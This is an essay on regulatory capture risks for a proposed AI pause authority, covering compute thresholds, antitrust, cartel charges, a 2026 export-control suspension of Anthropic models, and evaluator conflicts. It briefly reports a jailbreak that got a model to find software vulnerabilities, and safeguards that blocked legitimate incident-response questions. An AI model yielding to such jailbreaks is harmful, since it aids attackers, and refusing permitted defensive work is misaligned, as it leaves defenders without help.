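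Critics object to the low computing threshold in Anthropic's sample legislation. A passage in Hot Air says the draft defines frontier models as those trained on 10²⁵ operations, although today's frontier models use about 10²⁷ and the California and New York laws set the threshold at 10²⁶. Anthropic's June framework, which the company says the draft represents, does use 10²⁵, but it covers only developers that also have annual AI revenue above $500 million or an annual AI research and development budget above $1 billion. A university or small start-up with a model just over the threshold would be exempt. Citing the threshold alone therefore makes the framework sound much broader than it is, though the criticism would be fair if a final bill omitted the revenue and spending conditions.

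The choice of threshold makes no difference to the leading developers, whose models would far exceed both if they use 10²⁷ operations. It matters for large companies' older, smaller or cheaper models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, from 2024, had 405 billion parameters and trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which took about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, so only the lower threshold would cover it. DeepSeek's V3, released later that year, used only 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. It would fall below both thresholds, although it competed with models that had used far more computation.

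Developers may also try to avoid a threshold based on computation. The FRONTIER Act addresses one method by counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as part of the original training run. A developer could not use 8 × 10²⁵ operations in one stage and 3 × 10²⁵ in another and claim to be below 10²⁶. But the definition does not mention the computation that an older model uses to produce training data for a new one, or the extra computation that users use to get better answers from a finished model. Either can make a model below the threshold more capable than one would expect from its training computation.

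The FRONTIER Act would make this problem worse over time. It lets the Under Secretary raise the thresholds for computing power, revenue and spending, but not lower them. Mowshowitz's *AI #179 Part 2* (thezvi) describes an early objection that a hostile regulator could move the thresholds to suppress open models, whose weights anyone can download. The Act largely rules this out, since raising a threshold could only release models from the law.

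The FRONTIER Act requires the Under Secretary to consider advances in efficiency, which are a reason to lower the computation threshold, but grants only the power to raise it. If better methods halved the computation needed for a given capability every year, then after about three years and four months a developer could build with 10²⁵ operations what once took 10²⁶. An official who favoured the industry could exempt more models, but an independent one could never restore the original coverage. The EU's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, lets the European Commission change its threshold in either direction. Anthropic's framework is also better than the FRONTIER Act here, because it would have an agency review the criteria every year and suggests adding a threshold based on capability as dangerous models become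 cheaper to train.

### Who sits in the rooms

A capability threshold needs tests and scores, and Congress is unlikely to write them. Under the FRONTIER Act, each large developer would identify its own risk thresholds in a safety framework, subject to minimum requirements from the Under Secretary. Each verifier would propose its own benchmarks and methods when it applied for a licence. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to decide by regulation which changes to a model are large enough to require a new assessment.

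Those regulations would go through public comment, which is open to anyone but which companies can best afford. Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, examined 2,664 comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI, using software to extract the sources each comment cited. For comments of equal length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, governments and civil society groups supplied more research and legal sources. The researchers found little support for the idea that comments alone produce the information capture Wagner described.

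This is reassuring about comments but less so about influence, because the study measured what commenters gave the agencies and not what the agencies changed. Tran and colleagues cite earlier work by Susan Yackee and others finding that well-resourced commenters, particularly businesses, have disproportionate influence on final rules. If so, companies may not need to supply much evidence to shape a rule. A collection of public comments also omits private meetings.

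Europe relies more on committees. Under the AI Act, a company that follows an approved European standard is presumed to comply with the legal requirements it covers. A joint committee of two standards bodies, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, is writing the standards for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, found in *Bias Baked In* (2025) that 55% of the committee's 143 members came from companies or consultancies and 9% from civil society.

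The count covers individual experts who took part, but national standards bodies cast the formal votes, and the Commission can decline to give a standard legal effect. European law also requires standards bodies to encourage participation by consumer groups, trade unions and small businesses. But a final vote cannot easily fix a text if nobody had time to draft alternatives, and large companies can pay employees to attend meetings for years. Delay has made this harder to correct, because the standards missed their original deadline of April 2025 and that October the parent bodies allowed small groups of experts to finish the most delayed drafts.

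The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is closer to the work of a pause authority. Independent experts chaired the drafting, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations could take part. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German group, complained that model developers had separate workshops with the chairs. The Commission had announced these workshops openly, and the developers would have to follow the code, so the workshops alone are weak evidence of capture.

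Developers that sign the code's safety chapter must define their own tiers of systemic risk and explain how they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The Commission can challenge these choices, and the AI Act lets it enforce the underlying duties from August 2026, including by restricting a model or withdrawing it from the European market. But the Commission has to start from the developer's threshold, and an official who wants to act below it must first explain why the company's own experts set it in the wrong place.

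### The steel makers' votes

Companies sometimes capture a standard by filling the meeting that votes on it with their supporters. In *Allied Tube & Conduit v. Indian Head* (1988), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a vote by the National Fire Protection Association, a private body whose electrical code many state and local governments adopt as law. Indian Head made plastic conduit, the tubing that protects electrical wires, and wanted the code's 1981 edition to approve it. An association panel had supported the proposal, which then needed a majority at the annual meeting.

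Allied Tube, the largest American maker of steel conduit, agreed with other steel companies to pack the meeting. The companies recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against plastic. Allied's 155 recruits included a sales director's wife and employees from divisions that sold no electrical products. Group leaders used walkie-talkies and hand signals to tell the recruits when to vote. The proposal lost by 394 votes to 390. The association's board rejected an appeal because the steel companies had got around its rules without breaking them.

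This nearly meets Carpenter and Moss's test. The companies' intent is plain, and without their recruits the proposal would almost certainly have passed. The evidence that the vote harmed the public interest is weaker, since a rigged vote does not prove that plastic conduit was safe. The test also requires a consistent pattern, and this was a single vote.

The Court held that the companies were not immune from antitrust law merely because governments would later adopt the code. The ruling is a useful deterrent, but Indian Head could sue because it had lost sales. If frontier developers together weakened a test for dangerous models, the harm would fall on the public, and there might be no competitor with a reason to sue. Antitrust law also generally protects companies that petition legislators directly, so it offers no remedy against a company that gives Congress a draft bill.

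### Banks that measured their own risk

A drafter can keep the threshold strict but let the regulated company supply the number that is compared with it. Bank regulators did this under the Basel II rules, which Germany introduced in 2007. A bank must fund part of its lending with its own capital, to absorb losses. The new rules let banks, with a supervisor's approval, use their own models of the borrower's default risk to calculate how much capital each loan required.

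Markus Behn, Rainer Haselmann and Vikrant Vig studied the German reform in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*. Banks adopted the new approach at different times, so the researchers could compare loans assessed with the banks' own models with loans under the older, simpler rules. The banks' models underestimated default rates by 0.5 to 1 percentage points. Loans made under the new approach had higher default rates and losses, yet banks had to hold less capital against them.

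The banks charged higher interest on these loans, which suggests that they knew about the extra risk while reporting less of it to the regulator. Without that evidence, honest error could explain a poor forecast, particularly since the financial crisis began soon after the reform. The large banks that used the models also expanded their lending at the expense of smaller banks that did not.

A developer that ran the test for its own trigger threshold would have the same incentive to understate risk, and would be harder to catch. Loans default every year, so researchers could compare thousands of forecasts with results, but an authority may never learn whether a 2% estimate of catastrophe was too low. It could still look at how the developer behaves when its own money is at stake, which is the equivalent of the banks' interest rates. If a company told the authority that a model could not carry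 out serious cyberattacks, but kept the model off its own network for fear of an attack, officials would have good reason to doubt the test.

### What developers know that others don't

Keeping developers out of the drafting altogether would be a mistake. Their engineers know how much tools and repeated attempts improve a model's performance, which tests it has probably seen in training, and how a rival might evade a compute threshold. Officials without this knowledge might write a test that every model passes or that harmless models fail. Independent evaluators such as METR also know a good deal, but they learned much of it through access that developers granted.

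This argument covers only some of the six choices. Developers have special knowledge of which models, tests and elicitation methods matter, and can help explain what a given score means. But they have no special knowledge of how many deaths should justify a halt, how likely those deaths must be, or whether the government or the company should bear the burden of proof. Those are judgements about how much risk the public should accept, and Anthropic's lawyers deserve no more deference on them than Calvin does.

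## Using a halt against competitors

A developer that helps write a trigger threshold usually wants one that stops fewer models, but it might favor a halt that stopped only its rivals. An authority that ordered such halts would look strict while protecting one company from competition. Few of the people Wei and colleagues interviewed in 2024 worried about this, but critics now often accuse AI companies that ask for regulation of seeking this kind of protection.

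### Why companies sometimes ask for regulation

Stigler was mainly concerned with rules that keep competitors out of an industry. In *Raising Rivals' Costs* (1983), the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman showed that a company can also gain without keeping anybody out. A rule that raises everyone's costs can still increase the company's profits if it raises competitors' costs more. Suppose a rule costs the leading company $1 per unit and its rivals $3. If the rivals' higher costs push the market price up by $2, the leader earns $1 more on each unit it sells. More generally, the leader gains if the price it can charge for its existing output rises by more than its average cost. Raising rivals' costs is easier than a price war, because the leader doesn't have to sell at a loss or wait for a rival to go out of business.

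A company seldom gets such a rule by asking for higher profits. It has a better chance when others support the rule on moral grounds, as Bruce Yandle, an economist then at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described in his 1983 article on "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers benefited from the same laws because they had no legal competition on Sundays. The Baptists sincerely made a moral argument that politicians could repeat in public, and the bootleggers could benefit from it without ever meeting them.

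The self-interested supporters of a rule may have the most influence over its form. In *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (1981), Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler studied American limits on sulphur pollution from new power stations. The cheapest way to cut this pollution was often to burn low-sulphur coal from the western states. But the rules that followed a 1977 law in effect required new coal-fired stations to install scrubbers, which remove sulphur from the smoke, even if they burned low-sulphur coal. Environmental groups wanted cleaner air, and producers of high-sulphur eastern coal wanted to keep their customers. Whatever either group's motives, the pollution was harmful and requiring scrubbers was not a good way to reduce it.

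### Forty years without a new trunk airline

The Civil Aeronautics Board is the standard American example of control over entry. Congress created it in 1938, after the airlines had lobbied for regulation, and let it decide which airlines could fly between states, on which routes and at what fares. Over the next 40 years it admitted no new trunk (major long-distance) airlines. Between 1950 and 1974 it received 79 applications from companies that wanted to enter the industry and granted none. Meanwhile, mergers reduced the original 16 trunk airlines to about ten.

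The Civil Aeronautics Board's regulation of US airlines raised fares for passengers. Pacific Southwest Airlines, which was outside the Board's control because it flew only within California, charged roughly half as much as federally regulated airlines over similar distances. In 1971 the Board also let American, TWA and United agree to cut their flights on some transcontinental routes, an agreement that antitrust law would normally forbid.

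Erick Erickson, in a Townhall column that he says Anthropic's own Claude largely wrote, cites the Civil Aeronautics Board as a case in which the airlines took control of their regulator. The outcome suited the airlines, and most of the large ones fought deregulation in the 1970s, although United eventually supported it. But because they could not compete on fares, they competed with more frequent flights and better meals, which used up much of what they gained from regulation. The 1938 law allowed the Board to admit an airline only if "public convenience and necessity" required it. The statute is therefore partly to blame, and it is hard to say how much the airlines' later influence on the Board added.

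The Board's power also differed from a power to halt because an airline could not fly until the Board approved it. The Board could therefore exclude a newcomer by doing nothing. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can go ahead unless the Secretary of Commerce acts, and every order expires. A law that required official approval before each release would be much closer to the Board's system and much more useful to a company that wanted to keep rivals out.

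### When a leader gains from a halt

Suppose a leading developer and its closest rival are each about to release a new model. The rival's model would cost the leader $1 billion a month in lost business. A three-month halt on both models would save the leader $3 billion, but it would also delay the leader's own model. If that model were worth $0.5 billion a month, the delay would cost the leader $1.5 billion, leaving it $1.5 billion better off overall. At $2 billion a month, the delay would cost $6 billion and the leader would end up $3 billion worse off.

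Let r be the leader's monthly loss once the rival's model is available, v the monthly value of its own delayed model, and T the length of the halt in months. The leader's net gain is

T(r − v)

The leader gains from a halt only if r exceeds v, and the gain then grows with the length of the halt. Otherwise, a longer halt costs it more. For a dominant company, v may be small because a new product partly replaces sales of its old one, as the economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962. A leader with satisfied customers and a rival close behind is therefore the most likely to welcome a halt, and one whose next model would open up a large new market is the least likely.

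A halt may delay the leading company and its rival for different lengths of time. Suppose the leader gains r dollars for each month its rival is delayed and loses v dollars for each month its own model is delayed. If the halt delays the rival by T₁ months and the leader by T₂, the leader comes out ahead when T₁r exceeds T₂v. For example, if r is $1 billion and v is $2 billion, the leader benefits only if the halt delays its rival more than twice as long as it delays the leader.

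| What a three-month halt stops | Leader's net gain if its model is worth $0.5bn a month | If it is worth $2bn a month |
|---|---|---|
| Both companies' releases | +$1.5bn | −$3bn |
| Only the rival's release | +$3bn | +$3bn |
| Only the leader's release | −$1.5bn | −$6bn |
| Both companies' training, but the rival catches up by one month | +$0.5bn | −$4bn |

A halt on releases is most useful to a company that has just released a model, because it has no new release to delay. The start date of a general halt can therefore matter as much as its length. A halt on training protects a lead less, because rivals can use the time to study the leader's published methods, hire its engineers or collect better data, and may resume training closer behind the leader. A halt on internal use does the most harm to the company whose unreleased models help its researchers most, which is normally the leader.

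A rule that halts models above a threshold can in practice halt only one company. If only the leader's models exceed the threshold, the leader stops while everyone else continues, so a company in second place has a reason to lobby for a threshold just above its own models. Once the authority has cleared the leader's model and the rival's reaches the threshold, the rival has to stop while the leader continues. Followers can therefore use halts against leaders as well as the reverse, though most critics have concentrated on the leaders.

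### The cartel charge

The most prominent of these critics is David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was the Trump administration's AI and crypto czar and now chairs a council that advises the President on science and technology. In October 2025 he wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He blamed the company for state laws that he said were damaging start-ups. In August 2026 he called the proposed standards body modelled on FINRA a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices where American drivers queue for their licences. According to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026), a highly sympathetic account, he predicted that new models would wait in a similar queue and the result would be "pure regulatory capture".

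On 12 September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to "pace the frontier", and Altman agreed. The next day Sacks told them to go ahead without anyone's permission. In a post reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI's Bluff* (2026), he told them to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be "suspended so you can form a cartel" or that they needed outside evaluators to police their competitors.

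The charge rests on several premises, and the first is that the leading companies fear competition. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, told Tom's Hardware that these companies lack "huge moats". The article, *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, also cites Mozilla's estimate that open-weight models trail the best closed American models by just over four months. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, finds it suspicious that calls for a slowdown came as Chinese open-weight models were undercutting American prices.

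Sacks says nearly the opposite. He calls Anthropic and OpenAI a duopoly and notes their claim that their lead is widening. If they are right, r is small for every rival except the other member of the duopoly, and neither has much to gain from halting smaller companies. They could still gain by agreeing to compete less with each other. The American Conservative makes this argument, noting that both companies lose money and that pacing would let them cut spending without fearing that a more aggressive competitor would overtake them.

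If a halt also saved the leader $1.2 billion a month in training costs, even the leader whose model was worth $2 billion a month would come out $0.6 billion ahead over three months. But much of this spending goes on chips and data centres that companies have already bought or rented, so a short halt would save far less than a long one that they could plan for.

A cartel also needs a way to catch members who cheat. The American Conservative compares Amodei's plan to check that companies keep their safety commitments with the published railway rates that once stopped cartel members from offering secret discounts. The comparison is fair but limited, because an honest safety agreement needs the same checks. Evaluators who told companies about one another's schedules would be more worrying than evaluators who reported only to the government.

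### Small companies and open models

The second premise is that regulation would fall hardest on small competitors. Erickson argues that an audit is a fixed cost, which a large company can absorb but a start-up cannot, whereas liability grows with the harm a product does. If compliance cost $100 million a year, it would take 0.2% of revenue at a company with annual revenue of $50 billion, but 20% at one with $500 million.

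Anthropic replies that its proposals exempt small companies. Its co-founder Jack Clark said in October 2025 that simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups could benefit the whole industry, according to The Decoder. In August 2026, Amodei argued that such thresholds would slow frontier developers and leave room for others, according to Shopifreaks' *Dario Amodei rejects the claim that Anthropic pushes AI regulation* (2026).

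The thresholds are a good answer to the charge about start-ups, provided they survive in the final law, but they don't help a large challenger. Erickson thinks Meta, whose open models Anthropic and OpenAI can neither buy nor outspend, is the most exposed competitor. A growing company's costs would also jump when it crossed the threshold, just as it became a serious rival. The effect would be smaller in the FRONTIER Act's strictest category, which begins at $5 billion in revenue, because $100 million is only 2% of that.

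Critics also suspect that open-weight and Chinese models are the real target, but an American halt would do little against either. It cannot stop a Chinese company from training a model or recall weights that people have already downloaded. If customers switched to those models during a halt and the leader lost u a month as a result, its gain would fall to T(r − v − u). With r at $1 billion and v at $0.5 billion, the leader would lose money once u exceeded $0.5 billion. A company that mainly feared cheap Chinese models would do better to seek restrictions on those models or on the chips used to train them.

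Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have warned American policymakers about powerful Chinese open-weight models, and that OpenAI reportedly supports a bill to limit China's access to advanced chips. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has also lobbied for export controls. Commercial motives would explain these measures better than they would explain a halt, but there is also a safety case for the measures. Catherine Flick, a professor at the University of Staffordshire, points out that anyone can modify an open-weight model to remove its refusals, and that misuse is hard to prevent once the modified model is public.

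Restricting open models would also have a drawback for safety. When OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face could not use Claude to analyse the attack because Claude's safeguards blocked broad questions about cybersecurity. According to The American Conservative, the company instead used GLM, a Chinese open model.

### Evidence about motive

Some of Anthropic's critics accept that its leaders believe what they say. Von Thun thinks many views about AI safety are "very genuinely held", and Loke sees both safety concerns and commercial anxiety. In *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, Albergotti (2025) concludes from long experience with companies' claims that Amodei and Clark "aren't faking it". These are informed impressions, but the company's actions when safety would cost it money are better evidence.

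In 2023, when OpenAI's GPT-4 was the strongest model, Amodei urged a Senate committee to establish a testing and auditing regime. His company, Anthropic, had no lead to protect at the time, so he is unlikely to have sought regulation to entrench it. However, a follower can also gain from rules that slow the leader, so his early support shows consistency but does not rule out self-interest.

Anthropic has asked for stricter rules as its market position has improved. Amodei writes that in 2025 the company thought transparency laws were the right approach, and that the risks have since become clear enough to justify binding regulation. Better models strengthen Anthropic's market position and also increase the danger, so the timing is consistent with either a commercial motive or concern about safety.

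Anthropic's delay of its own training run is more persuasive. The company postponed the run for at least six weeks without any guarantee that competitors would wait, which puts it in the row of the table where only the leader stops. Six weeks would cost about $3 billion if the delayed model was worth $2 billion a month, or $0.75 billion if it was worth $0.5 billion a month. Outsiders do not know the true figure, and Sacks argues that slowing down is good business anyway, because customers want reliable models and a damaging cyberattack would expose the developer to lawsuits. But Anthropic has at least partly passed the test he proposed in September, when he said that companies would earn goodwill if they slowed down on their own, and that if they didn't, people would know they were after regulatory capture.

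The AEGIS draft is even stronger evidence that Anthropic does not intend to use halts against its competitors. A company planning to do so would want an authority that could easily order halts, but the draft makes them very hard to obtain. This is consistent with a company that fears a halt on its own models, and the draft's weaknesses are better grounds for suspecting corrosive capture than a cartel.

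Knowing everyone's motives would not settle whether a particular halt was justified. In the earlier example, a halt had expected benefits of $10 billion and cost society $5 billion, so a neutral body would order it. It would still be right to do so if a competitor had lobbied for the halt and stood to gain $3 billion, because most of that gain is money that another company would otherwise have earned. But if reduced competition cost customers a further $6 billion through higher prices and worse products, the total cost would be $11 billion, and the halt would do more harm than good even if everyone who supported it did so for moral reasons.

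### The suspension of Fable and Mythos

The United States has already imposed one halt that affected a single developer. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Three days later, US export controls forced it to withdraw both.

The events began when researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, that led Fable to identify software vulnerabilities. Herrera and Nolan (2026) report in *The week that changed AI* that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, happened to mention the problem to White House officials during a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, which he did the same day. Sources familiar with Amazon say he stressed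 that he was worried about every company's frontier models.

According to a US official quoted in Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick called Amodei on 12 June at President Trump's direction. That evening Lutnick sent a letter requiring a licence before any foreign national could use the models. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the order covered foreigners inside the United States, including the company's own employees. It therefore limited internal use as well as release. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut the models down for everyone by about 10 p.m.

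Lutnick's letter cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The letter relied on a power in a 2018 export-control law that the Commerce Department had apparently never used. Export-control specialists doubted that the power applied, because customers use these models remotely and the company doesn't export them. Bullock of LawAI called the letter's legal basis "very shaky".

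Officials also had older grievances. Before Fable's release, the National Security Agency (NSA) was already pressing for emergency export controls after Anthropic widened access to an earlier Mythos model. Anthropic had also fallen out with the Pentagon over the military use of its models. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), one administration official said Anthropic knew a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway, while a White House official said the Pentagon dispute was unrelated. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the administration, could not tell whether the order was "lawfare against Anthropic in particular or extreme national-security hawkery" (Nolan, *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, 2026).

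No published account shows that a competitor asked for the suspension or intended it. Amazon develops its own models, but it had far more to lose than to gain from damaging Anthropic. It had invested at least $13 billion in the company, and AI Central's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the stake added $16.8 billion to Amazon's earnings in the first quarter of 2026.

Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) says that at least five other companies also called senior officials on the evening of 11 June or the next morning. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* says that five other companies found the workaround while testing the release. Neither article names the companies, which might have been customers worried about security, direct rivals or both.

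Press reports weigh against OpenAI's involvement in the order, although it is the obvious suspect because GPT-5.5 stayed on sale while Fable was unavailable. A source told Axios that OpenAI had no insight into Anthropic's talks with the White House. OpenAI's own next model, GPT-5.6, was also on hold. The administration had pressed OpenAI to limit that model to selected partners, according to Fortune's *Sam Altman says OpenAI made many changes during talks with US officials* (2026), and the public got it only on 9 July, eight days after Fable returned. OpenAI may have gained some customers in June as a result of the order, but that wouldn't show that OpenAI helped bring it about.

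The order illustrates how a threshold can single out the leading developer. An administration official told Axios that other models did not pose the same threat because they had not reached Mythos's level. Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak had anything to do with that level. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 and several older Anthropic models could find the same vulnerabilities. If so, the evidence against Fable applied equally to models that the government left alone.

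Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting its position. The US official, however, told Axios that the government had run its own tests, and that CAISI and the NSA had rejected Anthropic's first set of changes. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new filter that it says blocks the technique in over 99% of cases.

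A warning from a private company thus led to a worldwide shutdown in little more than a day. A pause authority should want such warnings, because other developers are among the few organisations able to find a serious flaw. But a rival could also submit a report that is accurate but misleading, for instance by describing a weakness in the leader's model without mentioning that its own model has the same one. Officials can guard against this by running the same test on competing models before they halt any of them. In June, this testing would probably have taken a few days.

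After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. Fortune's *Anthropic Fable and Mythos are restored* (2026) notes that the initial group did not include OpenAI, although Anthropic invited others to join. Governments might later use the scale to decide when to act, so a rival that is not helping to draft it has reason to worry. But the proposal does not obviously favour Anthropic, because one of its four criteria is how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools. That criterion would generally give the worst scores to jailbreaks of the most capable model.

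### Competitors as regulators

Companies with seats on the authority could try to halt competitors without calling the Treasury. The Supreme Court considered a similar arrangement in *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015). An eight-member board regulated dentistry in North Carolina, and six of its members had to be practising dentists elected by other dentists. When beauty salons and kiosks began to whiten teeth at lower prices, dentists complained to the board, mostly about the prices and seldom about harm to customers. The board sent at least 47 letters ordering the whiteners and others to stop, and the whiteners left the market.

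States are normally immune from federal antitrust law when they restrict competition. The Supreme Court held, by six votes to three, that a board controlled by active members of the industry shares this immunity only if the state actively supervises it. A supervisor who does not compete in the market must actually review the substance of the board's decisions, not merely be able to, and must have the power to veto or change them.

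Justice Samuel Alito objected in dissent that an industry can capture a regulator in many ways, so it made little sense to ask only whether the regulator's members were active in the market. He had a point, because the Court's test would cover an AI board with a majority of serving Anthropic and OpenAI executives, but probably not one run by former employees who hoped to return. Still, the test is much easier to apply than Carpenter and Moss's, because it doesn't require proof of what the members intended.

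The ruling applies directly only to state bodies. Courts have generally allowed self-regulators such as FINRA to restrict competition where the Securities and Exchange Commission supervises them closely. Congress could also explicitly exempt a federal AI body. If it did, it could write the Court's conditions into the statute, so developers on the board could advise on a halt but an official with no stake in the industry would have to review the evidence and decide.

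Antitrust law does little to stop companies from asking the government to act against a rival. In 1961 the Supreme Court held that railroads had not broken the law by campaigning for restrictions on truckers, even if they meant to destroy the truckers as competitors. A developer that urged the Commerce Department to halt another company's model would have similar protection. That protection would be weaker if the developer knowingly gave false evidence at a formal hearing, because the Court has since said that the law tolerates misrepresentation less in such proceedings than in politics.

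Agreements between competitors carry a much greater legal risk, and good intentions are a weak defence. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had forbidden its members to compete on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap and dangerous buildings, but the Court held that a defendant cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is unsafe. AI developers who agreed to slow down would have to make a similar argument.

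The last premise of the cartel charge is that the companies do not really need antitrust relief. Amodei has asked for a "narrow waiver" covering certain conversations about safety. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. Sacks is right that a company can lawfully slow down alone. But that puts it at a disadvantage while its rivals continue, so even a company that cared only about safety would prefer an agreement.

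Companies that coordinate a slowdown face a real legal risk. By 20 September, four consumers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that the companies had illegally agreed to slow AI development. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination would need a waiver and Altman's that OpenAI would not wait for one. Public statements of agreement do not prove a conspiracy, and the consumers may well lose. The companies also lack official guidance. The federal agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024 and, according to AI Central, had not replaced them after public comments closed in May 2026.

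An antitrust waiver that let AI developers agree on the pace of development would repeat what the Civil Aeronautics Board did in 1971, when it let three airlines agree to fly less. Congress could instead allow developers to share test results, security flaws and incident reports, while forbidding agreements on prices, release dates or training schedules. If the public interest required all developers to slow down, a pause authority could order them to. Companies that obey a binding order are not conspiring, and the authority, which would not profit from the delay, would decide how long it lasted.

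## The charge that safety advocates could capture the authority

Even if no developer could use a pause authority against its rivals, the authority might still come under the influence of people who want every developer to slow down. This would be advocacy capture, meaning capture by a cause-driven network rather than by the regulated companies. The suspected network is the AI safety movement and its funders, many of whom belong to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement that has spent heavily on reducing the risk of human extinction.

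Critics tend to make the argument in fragments, which fit together roughly like this:

1. Few people can judge whether a frontier model is dangerous, and most of those who do not work for a developer come from the safety movement.
2. A handful of donors pay for the evaluators, the campaigners and the training of future officials.
3. The movement gives the risk of extinction far more weight than any other cost or benefit of AI.
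4. An authority that relies on these people will therefore order halts too readily, or never lift them.

Erickson's Townhall column states the first two premises bluntly, predicting that a new agency's expert advisers would come from nonprofits funded by the same donors and that METR would be the agency's evaluator.

The third premise would greatly lower the bar for a halt. In the earlier example, a neutral body ordered a halt once p, the chance that halting would avert the harm, exceeded 1%. Someone who thinks extinction would also destroy the value of all future generations might set H, the size of the harm, a hundred times higher, and would then order a halt once p exceeded 0.01%. Hardly any frontier model would pass. Legislators can settle this disagreement about values by stating which harms count. Officials who ignored the statute and used their own figure would depart from the public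 interest as Congress had defined it.

The fourth premise need not hold, however. If halting a careful developer let a careless one overtake it, the halt would increase the danger and p would be negative. A larger H would then strengthen the case against halting. Anthropic's founders have long defended building frontier models on similar grounds, so people equally afraid of extinction can disagree about a particular halt.

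### METR's people

Most of the evidence concerns METR, because Amodei named it as a suitable embedded evaluator. METR began as the evaluations team of Paul Christiano's Alignment Research Center, announced in September 2023 that it would become independent, and completed the separation that December. Its staff include former employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, according to the Argentine news site Infobae.

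METR has disclosed in one of its reports that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to AI companies' employees, and that it works in a shared research centre, Constellation, which also hosts some of those employees. Gyges (2026) quotes the disclosure in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* and considers it too mild. He argues that the rules for financial auditors would probably force METR to withdraw from judging Anthropic, since an accountant who had lived with or dated the people under audit would have a conflict of interest. The disclosure does not specify how many METR staff have these ties or whether those staff assess their friends' employers.

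The best-known family tie involves METR only indirectly. Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the movement's largest grantmaker, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei. Fortune (2025) reported that he joined Anthropic in January 2025 to work on its safety policy. Karnofsky does not work for METR, but some people have moved there from Open Philanthropy, including Ajeya Cotra, a former senior grantmaker who is on METR's current list of technical staff.

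METR also shares the movement's central worry. It warns in its mission statement that humanity could lose control of AI systems more capable than people, and that events might move too fast for anyone to respond once the danger is obvious. An evaluator with this view has a reason to look hard for danger, and perhaps to interpret ambiguous results as signs of it.

Still, the first premise is less true of the embedded evaluators than critics suggest. Accenture has no roots in the safety movement. Anthropic is also in early discussions with Hugging Face, whose business depends on people sharing models openly and would gain little from unnecessary halts.

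### METR's money

The most widely read version of the financial charge is a post of 14 September 2026 by Bass (2026), a Substack writer, which drew nearly 5 million views. Bass argues that METR cannot risk harming Anthropic because its money ultimately comes from Anthropic shares. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, gave the shares to charity. He and his wife, Cari Tuna, are also the main funders of Coefficient Giving. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic's AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeats the charge but says Protos did not check it. Other records support some parts of the story and contradict others.

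| Claim | What other records show |
|---|---|
| Moskovitz led Anthropic's first large funding round (Townhall) | Anthropic's 2021 announcement names Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as the leader and Moskovitz as a participant |
| Moskovitz's donated shares are worth more than $7.7 billion (Bass) | Forbes put the stake at no more than 0.8%. At Anthropic's May valuation of $965 billion, that gives $7.7 billion as a maximum |
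| The shares belong to the Good Ventures Foundation (Bass) | Moskovitz says they are "entirely in our foundation". Good Ventures' latest available tax filing does not name Anthropic |
| METR is on Anthropic's payroll (Bass) | METR says it has taken no money from AI companies, though it uses large amounts of free tokens |
| $10 million from Coefficient Giving reached METR through RAND (Gyges) | Gyges reports that a RAND programme funded by Coefficient Giving paid METR, but concedes he cannot prove that this was the plan |

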